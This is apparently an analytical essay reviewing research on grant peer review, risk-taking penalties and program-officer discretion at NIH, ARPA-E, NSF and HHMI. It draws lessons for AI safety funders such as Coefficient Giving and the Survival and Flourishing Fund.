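Most of the relationship between scores and citations remained after accounting for applicants' CVs, so the panels seem to have known something the CVs didn't show. The scores were most informative about the biggest successes. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%, and the difference was concentrated among the very best scores. But adding the scores to the CV didn't help screen out papers that hardly anyone cited.

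Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of these grants had scores too poor to be funded today. They analysed only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better and found that scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

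### Why both can be right

Li and Agha measured how much the average result changes with the score, while Fang and colleagues measured how well the score predicts a single grant's result. Even if average results really do differ by score, the score can be almost useless for predicting a single grant's result if grants with similar scores vary enough in their results.

In the data that Fang and colleagues used, a score one percentile point better was associated with 9.6 more citations. Scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so a score one standard deviation better predicted about 54 more citations. But the typical error in predicting a grant's citations from its score was about 600. Dividing 54 by 600 gives a correlation of 0.09, and squaring that shows that scores explained just under 1% of the variance in citations.

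The narrower range of scores doesn't seem to explain why the prediction looks weak. In Li and Agha's full sample, the average grant had 291 citations, and 18.6% of that is also about 54. The standard deviation of citations was 574, so scores explain roughly 1% of the variance there too.

The value of a 1% relationship depends on how many grants a funder makes. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and an agency funds the better half of applications instead of a random half. Its average score improves by 5 points, which corresponds to 48 more citations per grant, or about a sixth of the average. Across a thousand grants, that gain is nearly twice the difference expected from luck between two sets of grants. Across 20 grants, the difference from luck is about four times the gain, so a small fund could have equally good reviewers and never see the benefit in its own results.

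Two earlier NIH studies, which Fang and colleagues cite, found no correlation between scores and productivity. One covered just over 400 grants, and a study that size would miss a correlation of 0.09 more often than not. The other covered 1,492 grants at the heart institute, enough to detect a correlation that small most of the time, so panels there may really have predicted productivity less well.

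Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers should only identify the top 20% of applications and let NIH choose among them at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one of its programs. Whether that would be an improvement depends on whether 48 citations per grant are worth the reviewers' time, and neither team accounted for the cost of reviewing.

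### What funded grants leave out

Li and Agha deliberately left out rejected applications. Grant money helps a laboratory publish, so comparing funded with unfunded applicants would have mixed up the reviewers' ability to predict results with the effect of the grant. The drawback is that neither analysis can show how good the rejected applications were.

Li and Agha think NIH probably rejects few outstanding projects, because better scores went with better results among the grants it funded. That assumes the trend continues among applications for which they had almost no data. Fang and colleagues think NIH leaves a lot of productive research unfunded, and they have some evidence for it. NIH used to fund a larger share of applications, so the results of older grants at the 15th percentile are evidence of roughly what institutes lose when they fund only up to the 10th. This evidence doesn't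 cover applications that NIH would have rejected in any year.

The selection also distorts the comparison among funded grants. NIH usually funds a poorly scored application only if an official sees merit in it, so these grants are probably better than their scores suggest, which makes panels look worse at prediction than they are. Fang and colleagues point out that such grants also often come late in the fiscal year with reduced budgets, which could lead to fewer papers and bias the comparison in the panels' favour.

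An AI safety fund that analyzed its own scores would have an even narrower range to study. If the ARM Fund approves applications with an average above 2.5 on a scale from −5 to +5, it will see results only for the top quarter of the scale. Even if scores and results were weakly correlated in that range, its managers might still be able to recognize a bad project.

### What happens to researchers who take risks

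Li and Agha take their result on highly cited papers as evidence against the complaint that reviewers turn away risky projects with a chance of great influence. But a panel could predict citations well and still be too cautious, if it rewards projects that look likely to be major successes and marks down those whose outcomes are less certain.

Azoulay and Greenblatt approached this through renewals. When an NIH grant runs out, the researcher can compete for another period of funding, called a cycle. They examined 103,164 cycles between 1980 and 2015, of which NIH renewed 45%. There is no agreed way to measure risk in science, so they used four measures, each based on the papers a grant had produced before the renewal decision:

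- Extreme results: the gap between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers, after allowing for their age.
- Disruption: whether later researchers cite a paper without citing the work it built on, which suggests that the paper replaced that work.
- Pivoting: the share of the papers' pairs of MeSH terms that the researcher hadn't used in the previous five years.
- Standing out: the share of those pairs that didn't appear in the abstracts of other grants from the same institute, study section and year.

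The riskiest grants were renewed less often than the safest on all four measures, after adjustment for the researcher's age, record, institution and study section.

| Measure of risk | Renewal gap between riskiest and safest | Gap after also adjusting for the grant's publications |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results | 9.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Disruption | 11.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Pivoting | 6.9 points | 9.2 points |
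| Standing out | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

It isn't clear which column better estimates the penalty for risky work. Without the second adjustment, some of the gap may reflect weaker researchers, who publish less and also happen to score as risky. But taking risks can itself reduce the number of papers a researcher publishes, and the adjustment would then remove part of the penalty.

After the second adjustment, the most disruptive grants were still renewed less often than the least disruptive ones, but slightly more often than the middle group. The remaining gap therefore comes entirely from the high renewal rate of the least disruptive grants. For the other three measures, the groups are the top and bottom tenths of grants. For disruption, Azoulay and Greenblatt ranked each grant's most disruptive paper against the whole medical literature, so the groups aren't tenths of the sample.

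Novel grants, those whose papers used combinations of terms that had first appeared within the past three years, had higher renewal rates, by about as much as risky grants had lower ones. The evaluators at the medical school penalised novel proposals, but they were reading ideas that nobody had tested, whereas a panel considering a renewal can see that a novel project has already led to published papers.

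The penalty for risk was steeper for new investigators, meaning those in their first cycle of a major NIH grant. It was about 80% steeper for standing out, 32% for extreme results, 25% for pivoting and 15% for disruption. The difference for disruption could be due to chance, as could the difference for pivoting after adjustment for publications.

### How much of the penalty is real

Azoulay and Greenblatt describe their results as robust correlations and don't claim that risk-taking caused the lower renewal rates. Something they couldn't measure, such as a researcher's carelessness, might produce both erratic papers and failed renewals. They calculated that such factors could explain the whole penalty only if they mattered more than all the factors the study adjusted for.

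They also had no access to the renewal applications, so they assumed that a researcher who took risks in one cycle would propose to do so in the next. That may be wrong for someone who had just changed fields and wanted to stay in the new one. One of their checks was meant to show that NIH penalizes a change of direction even if the panel had approved it in the original proposal. But in the working paper, the column for those grants has exactly the same figures as the full sample, including the number of grants, so the table can't support that conclusion.

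*Scientific risk-taking and grant funding* (Azoulay 2023), an earlier account of the project, describes two more problems. Nobody had validated the four measures against experts' judgments of what is risky. The public data also don't distinguish researchers whom NIH turned down from those who never applied again. Azoulay and Greenblatt expect that most grantees do apply again, since a laboratory often depends on the money.

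As with the studies of scores, the data cover only funded grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt think this makes their estimate a lower bound, because the riskiest proposals may never have got a first grant. Some researchers may also not have submitted their riskiest ideas to NIH.

Even if the penalty is real, it might be sensible, because riskier projects fail more often and some of them weren't good bets. But Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think the penalty is too harsh.

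The penalty for risky work is steeper where reviewers know least, among new investigators and, on some measures, in more novel areas. The paper argues that a funder should take more risk there because it has more to learn. That is reasonable, but the pattern could also arise without any special dislike of risk. One failed grant is a new investigator's whole record, but it might be only a tenth of the record of someone with ten grants. Reviewers who judged everyone purely on past results would therefore react more strongly to a newcomer's failure.

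Among renewed grants, patents also tended to cite the riskier ones more often. That could be because NIH held risky grants to a higher standard, but they could also do better under the same standard. Suppose NIH renews every grant worth at least 5, safe grants are worth between 4 and 6, and risky ones between 0 and 10. If the values are evenly spread, the renewed safe grants will average 5.5 and the renewed risky ones 7.5. For extreme results, the patent finding also reversed after adjustment for the grant's publications.

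Azoulay and Greenblatt point out at the end of their paper that a good but risky project and a poor idea can both produce nothing, which makes them hard to tell apart afterwards. This may be the most useful point here for an AI safety funder. The LTFF's rejection of the applicant who had produced nothing from an earlier grant looks like good judgment, but a fund that rejected everyone with that record would also turn away people whose risky projects had failed.

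### A funder that tolerates failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is a private research organization that supports biomedical scientists. At the time of the main study comparing it with NIH, HHMI appointed scientists for five years and usually renewed the appointment at least once. It funded "people, not projects", so its investigators could drop an idea that wasn't working. The first renewal review was lenient, and anyone who lost the appointment got two more years of money while looking for other support. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years and tied the researcher to a defined project.

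*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The sample was 73 scientists whom HHMI supported from 1993 to 1995 and 393 prize winners, followed until 2006, according to a blog post by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (*make better science less limits longer time*, 2009). The researchers gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI group and compared how each group's output changed over time.

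HHMI support was associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. The investigators also published 35% more "flops", papers with fewer citations than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpret the increase in both hits and flops as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks. The HHMI group also changed topics more and used newer keywords.

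The 35% increase in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it seems, because the HHMI investigators also wrote 39% more papers, and about that many more flops would be expected even if they took no more risks. Each paper was about as likely to flop as before and about 40% more likely to be a top paper, which looks more like better work than riskier work. The change in topics is better evidence of exploration.

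HHMI also chose these people because it expected them to do exceptional work. Adjusting for past publications can't fully correct for this selection, since a committee may notice promise that doesn't yet show in a publication record. HHMI investigators had more resources and higher status too, which could attract talented students and more citations. The study therefore can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure.

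Coefficient Giving already resembles HHMI in how much weight it puts on the person. But according to Manso's theory, which underlies the HHMI study, researchers explore more if the funder commits in advance to keep supporting them after an early failure. A grantee who has to persuade an investigator again next year doesn't have that assurance, even if the investigator is supportive. HHMI also made its commitment to scientists with excellent records, so the results provide little evidence about offering it to someone who has published nothing.

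An experiment could separate the effect of a longer grant from the effect of selecting good people. Azoulay proposed that NIH randomly choose some new grantees and tell them their grants would last one to five years longer than planned. A large AI safety funder could do the same with people it had already decided to support.

### What researchers would do with fewer constraints

Records of past grants don't include the projects that researchers never proposed, but a survey by Fast Grants gives some idea of them. Fast Grants was a philanthropic program that the economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up in April 2020 to fund Covid research. Its application took less than half an hour, and its first decisions came within 48 hours.

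According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, 78% of the grant recipients who answered told the program that they would change their research a lot if they had unconstrained, permanent funding. The news report *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021) gives the number of responses as 81. The most common changes were making projects more ambitious, working outside their usual field and testing ideas that others considered unlikely or without merit.

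Permanent money would free a researcher from reviewers and also end the constant search for the next grant, and the question did not separate the two. The result is therefore weaker evidence that cautious reviewers hold science back than it is often taken to be. More than 55% of respondents said they spent over a quarter of their working time on applications. Some of the 78% may have been thinking mainly of secure funding, which a funder could offer without choosing bolder work.

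The respondents also had reason to like Fast Grants. The program had made 260 grants by the end of 2020, so at most about a third of those recipients answered. Researchers happy with ordinary grants may never have applied. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), which excerpts the founders' own article, reports that 64% of respondents wouldn't have done the work without the grant, while the news report gives 67%. Neither figure shows whether the work was better than what other funders would have supported, a question the philosopher Shahar Avin raised in the news report.

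AI safety funders could ask their grantees the same question, preferably through someone with no say over future grants. If many grantees named a project they had never proposed because they assumed the funder wouldn't like it, the funder would learn of caution that its review scores don't show.

### Without citations, and with possible harm

All of these studies needed a way to tell good results from bad ones. In biomedicine, citations and patents are imperfect substitutes for better health, as Li and Agha acknowledge, but most researchers accept them as some evidence of a good result. AI safety has no accepted equivalent. A policy project, for example, might succeed because an official quietly changed a draft rule, which citations and patents might not record.

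Counting renewals doesn't solve the problem, because the person at an AI safety funder who decides on the second grant may have championed the first, and so have a reason to think it went well. At NIH, applicants have to persuade a panel of outside scientists again. A high renewal rate at an AI safety funder could therefore reflect good grants or grantmakers' loyalty to their earlier choices. Support from a second funder would be more informative, provided that funder wasn't relying on the first one's opinion.

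Citation counts also don't measure harm, since no project can have fewer than zero citations. If a safety project produced a technique that mostly helped companies build more powerful systems faster, other researchers might cite it heavily, and Li and Agha's method would then count it as one of the fund's greatest successes. The ARM Fund's scale includes negative scores, but nothing in the NIH data corresponds to them.

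In the archival studies, NIH scores were best at identifying the most successful projects and did not help screen out papers that few people cited. A biomedical funder can accept that, but an AI safety funder may find it less reassuring because it may care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about finding the best ones. Low citation counts also don't measure harm, and the researchers did not examine whether reviewers can recognize a harmful project in advance.

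How much caution is excessive depends partly on whether failed projects do harm. Suppose a safe project is worth 8, and a risky one has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. The risky project has an expected value of 10, so a funder that turned it down would be too cautious. If failure instead did harm worth −3 on average, the expected value would fall to 7.3 and the safe project would be the better choice. A funder could therefore be right to penalise risk in a project that might do harm, even if the same penalty would be a mistake at NIH.

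However, many risky AI safety projects would do no damage if they failed. If a mathematician spends two years on a theory of agents and proves nothing, the loss is mostly the time spent. A public campaign, by contrast, might be almost certain to go ahead as planned and still turn politicians against the cause. A fund that gives each application a single "downside" score is likely to treat these two projects alike, so it would help to record the chance of failure separately from the damage the project could do.

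### Who a private funder has to satisfy

One explanation for NIH's caution is that it spends public money. In the news report on Fast Grants, the economist Donna Ginther says this gives public funders a much lower tolerance for failure. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that officials may want to show politicians steady success instead of a string of failures and an occasional triumph. A donor spending their own money doesn't have to justify failures to politicians, which is a reason to expect a smaller penalty for risky work in AI safety.

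But the NIH data don't show how much of the penalty comes from accountability. Azoulay and Greenblatt list several other possible causes, including reviewers' discomfort with uncertainty, committees that reward consensus, and researchers who avoid risk because they expect others to. AI safety grantmakers could also be uncomfortable with uncertainty. To isolate the effect of accountability, a study would have to apply the same measures of risk to public and private funders of similar work, and none of these did.

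Private funders also have reputations to protect, as the LTFF's departing lead found. This pressure differs from the one at NIH, because a grant can embarrass a charity even if the project works, and an uncontroversial technical project may fail without embarrassing anyone. Concern for reputation would probably discourage controversial projects more than uncertain ones.

Grantees' dependence on one funder could also discourage risky work. NIH provided nearly two-thirds of all public and philanthropic money for US biomedical research in 2012, and Azoulay and Greenblatt worry that its caution could spread to other funders. AI safety funding is more concentrated. In the bulletin's figures for 2025, Coefficient Giving accounted for about 80% of the money from the six funders listed. Researchers may have few other sources of funding if they lose its support, so they could choose safe projects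 even if everyone at Coefficient would gladly have funded riskier ones.

Coefficient's staff, in turn, depend mostly on Good Ventures. One donor who accepts failure can protect a grantmaker better than any rule at a public agency. But if that donor became more cautious, most of the field's funding could shift away from risky work at once. No study has measured how either kind of dependence affects the risks that AI safety researchers take.

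A funder could begin to check whether it penalises risky work by recording, when it makes each grant, how likely the project is to succeed and what an honourable failure would look like. Later it could compare how often people got another grant after an ambitious project failed and after a routine one failed. Reliably detecting a gap of 10 percentage points, about the size Azoulay and Greenblatt found for extreme results, would require nearly 400 failures of each kind, so funders would have to pool their records.

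## Program officers who may overrule reviewers

If panels are too hard on risky work, an agency can keep its reviewers and let a staff member overrule them. A well-informed officer might then fund a good project despite a low average score from the panel, but a badly informed one might fund a hunch or a friend. Two US studies compared staff decisions with reviewers' scores and seem to reach opposite conclusions.

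### Energy projects that divided the reviewers

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds early energy technology for the US government. It hires technical experts as program directors for three years at a time. Each director designs a program around a target, such as a much cheaper electric-car battery, and invites proposals. Outside experts comment on every full proposal and score it from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, and applicants can reply. The program director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

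*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines 1,216 proposals to ARPA-E from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. Proposals had three reviews on average. For each program, Goldstein and Kearney identified the proposals that would have won if the agency had funded the same number strictly by average score. The battery program, for example, funded 9 of 74 proposals, so the cut-off would have been the ninth-best score.

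Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% had scored below their program's cut-off. If directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been close to 69%. So the scores had some influence, but directors often overruled them.

Directors favored proposals that reviewers disagreed about. Suppose two proposals in the same program both average 3, one with scores of 3, 3 and 3 and the other with 2, 3 and 4. According to the study's estimates, the second would be about 14 percentage points more likely to win funding. One standard deviation more disagreement raised a proposal's chances about a third as much as a one standard deviation better average did. For the scientists in Carson and colleagues' experiment, the ratio was only a tenth.

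That result lost statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. They had more robust evidence that a high top score helped a proposal, while a low bottom score barely hurt it. Directors seem to have wanted at least one enthusiastic reviewer and given little weight to a hostile one.

Among proposals with the same average score, program officers also tended to choose those that reviewers called "creative". But the word appeared in only 2% of reviews, and it was one of fifteen that the researchers tested. Luck alone would make at least one of fifteen words look that important roughly one time in ten.

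The projects that directors funded despite low scores did about as well as the others. The comparisons below adjust for program, award size and type of organization. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Early result | Share of all projects | Difference for rescued projects | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 5.5 points lower | 20 lower to 9 higher |
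| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 points higher | 20 lower to 25 higher |
| Private funding, a new company or similar | 32% | 3.1 points higher | 14 lower to 20 higher |
| Any of these | 75% | 4.2 points higher | 10 lower to 18 higher |

These intervals are so wide that the rescued projects could have been much worse or much better. Projects that ARPA-E would have rejected if it had ranked proposals by their lowest score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, so the hostile reviewers may have noticed real problems. But with fifteen such comparisons, one result like that could easily be chance.

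Even if the low-scoring proposals that directors funded had done exactly as well as the high-scoring ones, there would be two possible explanations. Directors may have picked the best of the low-scoring proposals, or the scores may not have predicted these outcomes at all, in which case a lottery might have done as well. Goldstein and Kearney couldn't tell which, because they had no results for the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down. They also describe publications and patents as highly imperfect signs of progress toward a goal that will take decades.

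### NIH fellows whom staff chose or passed over

*Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020) includes data on people whom staff turned down. It covers 14,276 people who applied from 1996 to 2008 for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship, which costs around $60,000, and tracks their NIH funding until 2015.

Study sections score these applications, but staff have much more say over them than over large research grants. Program officers read the applications and the reviewers' summaries, then argue in a meeting for the applicants who best fit the institute's priorities. Only about one applicant in ten was in a funding round where the institute simply followed the scores.

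Suppose an institute made ten awards, to the applicants ranked 1 to 8, 11 and 14. Ginther and Heggeness would say it "skipped" numbers 9 and 10 and "reached" for numbers 11 and 14. They compared similar applicants from the two groups on whether they later won an NIH research project grant of their own.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a later research grant |
|---|---|
| Reached, compared with skipped | 5.1 points lower |
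| Reached, compared with funded in order | 5.0 points lower |
| Skipped, compared with funded in order | 5.1 points lower |

In the first row, the applicants staff funded ahead of better-scoring ones did worse than those they skipped, despite getting the fellowship. Ginther and Heggeness conclude that peer review predicts success better than staff discretion, and that institutes should fund strictly by score until the money runs out.

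The three rows are inconsistent, however. If the reached and the skipped each trailed those funded in order by about five points, they should have been level with each other. The researchers matched different groups of people for each comparison, so the numbers needn't add up exactly, but a discrepancy as large as the effect is a reason to distrust the effect's size. The two groups were almost level in another comparison in the paper. Compared with applicants who had poor scores and no award, the skipped were 8.3 points more likely to win an R01, NIH's standard grant for independent researchers, and the reached were 7.8 points more likely.

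The direction of the result is more certain. The skipped applicants did at least as well without the fellowship as the reached applicants did with it. A fellowship presumably helps, so when staff and reviewers disagreed about who would later win NIH grants, the reviewers were probably right more often.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies compared projects or people that staff had funded despite weaker reviews with ones that reviewers and staff both liked. At NIH, the group with weaker reviews did 5 points worse on later research grants. At ARPA-E, the intervals are easily wide enough to include a 5-point difference in either direction. The results conflict less than the studies' conclusions do, because only the NIH study was large enough to detect a modest disadvantage.

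There are also reasons to expect differences. ARPA-E told its directors to take risks and find technology that could transform the energy system. The directors were experts in the subject and had designed the program. A reviewer might see six proposals, but the director saw all of them, could see how they would fit together, and could fund several rival battery designs in the hope that one would work.

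One NIH institute, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, says that it considers its priorities, the balance of its portfolio and whether an applicant has other research support. NIH's staff weren't trying to predict who would win the most grants. If they pass over a strong applicant who already has money, and that person goes on to succeed, that success counts against the staff in the study. But passing over the applicant may have been the right decision for a funder that cares about how much difference its money makes.

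The measure of success also favored the reviewers. Study sections score applications for later NIH grants, so Ginther and Heggeness tested whether one panel's opinion of a young researcher predicts another panel's. If NIH panels share a dislike of some kinds of work, early scores would predict later rejections even if the reviewers misjudged the science. A researcher who left for industry and developed a successful drug would count as a failure. ARPA-E's measures weren't much closer to its real goal, but they didn't depend on another panel at the same agency.

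Ginther and Heggeness propose an experiment that would be more conclusive than either study. NIH would randomly assign its study sections to three groups. In the first, staff could choose freely among the scored applications. In the second, staff could depart from the scores only under written rules, and would have to record each departure. In the third, NIH would draw lots among the best-scoring applications.

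### Small grants with no outside review

Staff in both of these cases could overrule reviewers, but the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of US science outside medicine, also ran a scheme without reviewers. From 1990 to 2006, its Small Grants for Exploratory Research let program officers award up to $200,000 on their own judgment. The agency made 4,972 of these awards, worth $284 million. The average award was about $57,000, close to the LTFF's 2022 average of around $40,000.

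Most awards began with a conversation, much as at Coefficient Giving. A researcher would discuss an idea with a program officer, who might suggest dropping it or encourage a proposal of a few pages. By the time someone applied, the officer usually liked the idea. In 2005, 76% of applications succeeded, more than three times the rate for reviewed proposals.

Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, interviewed staff, traced citations and surveyed more than 4,000 grantees, about 80% of whom replied. One of their success stories is a grant from the early 1990s for reading DNA by passing it through a tiny hole, or nanopore. Nobody had suggested this in the refereed literature, and the proposal relied on both chemistry and physics. The program officer saw that it could make sequencing far cheaper. The resulting paper was widely cited, and a research community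 formed around the technique.

Wagner and Alexander judged that more than 10% of the awards led to transformative results. That would be about 500 awards, which is hard to believe if "transformative" means creating a new field, as they suggest at one point. They chose the five cases they describe in detail from projects that the grantee or the program officer had already singled out. They had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many similar results the same researchers would have produced with ordinary grants.

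They also argue that a success rate this high means staff were too cautious, because a really risky program would fail more often. That may be true, but officers who were good at choosing projects would also have a high success rate. If we treat the success rate only as a measure of how much risk staff took, no result could count against the program.

The grantees' later proposals are more informative. Among grantees known to have submitted a regular proposal based on their results, 73% won an award and 18% were turned down, with the rest still waiting. Panels therefore liked most of this work once they saw it. The small grants may have turned strange ideas into convincing ones, as in the nanopore case, or most of the ideas may never have been very strange and staff were using the scheme to save time. But a quarter of the grantees surveyed said an extremely important reason for applying was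 that a panel would find their idea too risky, too new, too controversial or too far from conventional thinking.

NSF allowed staff to spend up to 5% of its budget this way, but an internal review in 2001 found that they spent only about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspect that NSF didn't reward people for taking risks. ARPA-E's directors had less to fear because they would leave after a few years anyway. So permission to overrule reviewers may change very little at a funder where a failed grant hurts an officer's career more than a missed opportunity does.

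### The case for hits-based giving

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), the best-known argument for discretion in AI safety funding, goes further than anything the agencies tried. Karnofsky published it on the website of Open Philanthropy, where at the time he and Cari Tuna had to approve every grant recommendation.

He judges grants by their expected value. To him, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He suspects that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does, so he would support projects that are more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit is large enough. One of his examples is the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution. Another is Katharine McCormick, who he says, citing a historian, was the sole funder of crucial early research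 on the contraceptive pill.

He argues that if everyone could see the value of such an opportunity beforehand, someone else would probably have paid for it already. The best grants will therefore tend to have little evidence behind them, and many experts will disagree with them. The case for them may depend on years of conversations and reading that nobody could summarize in a memo. He thinks a decision that many people reach by compromise will usually be reasonable but is unlikely to be extraordinary. He wanted as few people as possible to make decisions, and hoped eventually to defer to whoever knew most about each cause. Toner's 50/40/10 rule was a practical version of this.

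Karnofsky accepted risks that agency rules try to prevent. He shared a house with friends from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He refused to bar his friends from advising him or asking for money, because that would have excluded some of the people whose opinions he valued most. Instead, he wanted staff to disclose their connections, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues without such ties. He admitted that the approach carries a real risk of being overconfident and underinformed, and of looking that way. Open Philanthropy later described hits-based giving as one of the ideas still central to its grantmaking.

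His historical examples are all successes. In a footnote he acknowledges that there may have been many failed projects for each success, but replies that he wasn't choosing from a huge number of philanthropists. The examples still show only that a donor with an unusual view can be right, not how often such donors are right or whether a panel of agricultural scientists would have rejected Rockefeller's program.

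### What defenders of panels can reply

Someone who trusts panels can agree that a few hits matter most and still doubt that one person is best at picking them. Li and Agha found that NIH scores were most informative about the biggest successes. If that holds elsewhere, a funder looking for hits has more reason to consult a panel, because missing a hit is such a large loss.

Believing that you know something others don't is also weak evidence that you do. Ginther and Heggeness cite research finding that statistical rules predicted better than clinicians did, and that managers made worse hires when given discretion. Those clinicians and managers presumably thought they knew from experience something the rules left out. A mistaken grantmaker and a brilliant one could both describe their favorite grant in Karnofsky's terms, as a neglected idea that takes unusual knowledge to appreciate.

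Experience would eventually correct a mistaken grantmaker, but hits-based giving makes this slow because a run of failures may be only bad luck. Outside reviewers can give their opinion before a grant is made. "You always want to have a reality check for your work," Ginther said in the University of Kansas' *Peer review process best method to determine scientific funding, study finds* (2020).

This reply seems right about advice but not about votes. Karnofsky argues against requiring agreement, and his safeguards include seeking out people who disagree. ARPA-E satisfied both sides by asking roughly three outsiders for their opinions, letting the applicant respond, and leaving the decision to one person, who could back a proposal with only one supporter.

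### When the officer has no reviews to overrule

An invented example shows how much those outside opinions could help. As before, one of two proposals is better by one standard deviation of merit, and each outside reviewer has a reliability of 0.2. The table gives the chance of choosing the better proposal when the funder follows the average of three reviewers, when it follows the officer alone, and when the officer weights both sources optimally. It assumes everyone's errors are independent.

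| Officer's own reliability | Reviewers' average alone | Officer alone | Officer who weighs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, the same as one reviewer | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| 0.5, much better informed | 73% | 76% | 83% |

If a program officer knows no more than the reviewers, ignoring their reviews does harm, which may be roughly what happened with the NIH fellowships. An officer who knows much more is right to overrule reviewers sometimes, but would still make better decisions with their reviews than without them. Reviews help less if the officer chooses reviewers who share the officer's assumptions, or gives too much weight to a personal impression.

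AI safety program officers resemble ARPA-E's directors in most respects. Both specialize in a subject, look for projects that serve a mission, and can take risks that a panel might not. But ARPA-E's directors started with several independent written opinions, while an investigator at Coefficient Giving may have only the conversations they chose to have. The AI safety officer therefore belongs in the table's "officer alone" column. The NSF scheme is the closer match in this respect, but the study evaluating it is the weakest of the three.

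ARPA-E's directors also had targets that anyone could check. The target for the battery program was a system that stored at least 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour. A director who backed an unpopular design would find out within a few years whether it was getting close to the target. Few AI safety grants have a target like that, so an officer who is often wrong may stay confident for longer.

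The fellowship study is more relevant when a funder supports people at the start of their careers, as the LTFF often did. These applicants have short records, and a grantmaker who has met one for an hour may overestimate how much they learned. The study is a reason for funders to collect a few independent scores before choosing among such applicants, and to overrule those scores less readily than they would for an unusual research project led by someone whose work they know well.

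A funder could reproduce most of ARPA-E's review process with little extra work. For grants above a certain size, the officer could ask two or three outsiders for a score and a page of comments before deciding, then write a sentence or two explaining any decision that went against the scores. The funder should also keep a list of the well-scored proposals that the officer turned down and look at them again a few years later. Without that list, it couldn't learn whether the officer's picks were better than the projects they replaced, which is also a gap in the ARPA-E study.

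### NIH's move toward discretion

NIH staff could depart from reviewers' rankings long before 2025, but they had to explain why. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Selected NIH Institutes Met Requirements for Documenting Peer Review* (2021) examined new grants that six institutes made in 2018. When an institute funded an application ahead of one with a better score, policy required a written reason linked to the original call for proposals. The reasoning was missing for 37 of 109 such grants in the sample.

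The inspectors recognized that NIH benefits from this discretion, but worried that without records nobody could rule out undue influence. In an earlier case, the environmental health institute had used its discretion for 14% of its grants on bisphenol-A, a chemical in plastics, compared with 4% of its other grants. The rules allowed this, but the inspectors thought favoring one subject so often could look improper. The Good Science Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to improve science funding, opposed the requirement and asked why NIH should have to follow reviewers so strictly.

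The federal government then gave officials much more discretion over grants. An executive order of 7 August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, required agencies to have senior political appointees review discretionary grants. It keeps peer review as advice, but appointees must use their own judgment and may not routinely defer to reviewers. Where applicable, grants must also advance the president's policy priorities. On 15 August, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, issued a memorandum setting agency-wide priorities. NIH ended paylines in January 2026, though study sections still score applications.

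The results of these changes, good or bad, should not be treated as a test of Karnofsky's argument. He wanted the person who knows most about a subject to make the decisions. A political appointee has authority because of who appointed them, and may know nothing about the science. The order also has appointees judge whether a project fits the president's priorities. That is a poor guide to whether the project will work, so an appointee could judge correctly every time without choosing better research.

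Ending paylines on its own might have been a useful experiment, because it lets an institute's scientists back a promising application with a mediocre score. But the new priorities and the appointees' reviews began within the same few months. If grants from 2026 turn out badly, the cause could be poor judgment by program staff, or good judgment that an appointee overrode. Telling these apart would require a record of who moved each application up or down and why, and the inspectors had found that record missing in a third of cases.

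Evidence from Kazakhstan suggests that discretion can reward closeness to the people deciding when they are insiders and not necessarily experts. *Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,488 applications to a 2017 competition. Anonymous specialists scored the applications, then panels of local science managers made the final decisions. The specialists' scores explained little about who won. The most important factor was how close an applicant's organization was to the people deciding.

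AI safety program officers usually know their subject, so this is weak evidence about them too. But they often work close to their applicants, and they answer to a donor. If a donor rules out a kind of grant, the officer's record will partly reflect the donor's preferences. A funder that wanted to judge the officer would need to note which grants the officer wanted to make but couldn't.

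## Recommenders, regrantors and funding on one person's enthusiasm

A donor who wants the advantages of discretion can let several people each direct a share of the money. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and one of AI safety's largest donors, does this through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund recruits recommenders who discuss the applications together but don't vote on them, so an application can succeed with a single supporter.

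### The S-process, step by step

SFF calls its procedure the S-process, short for "simulation process", because the software simulates where the money would go if the donor trusted each recommender more or less.

Applicants normally need a Speculation Grant before the recommenders will consider them. This is an early payment that can be approved by someone whom Tallinn or an adviser trusts. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. A recommender can add an application that lacks one, but rarely does.

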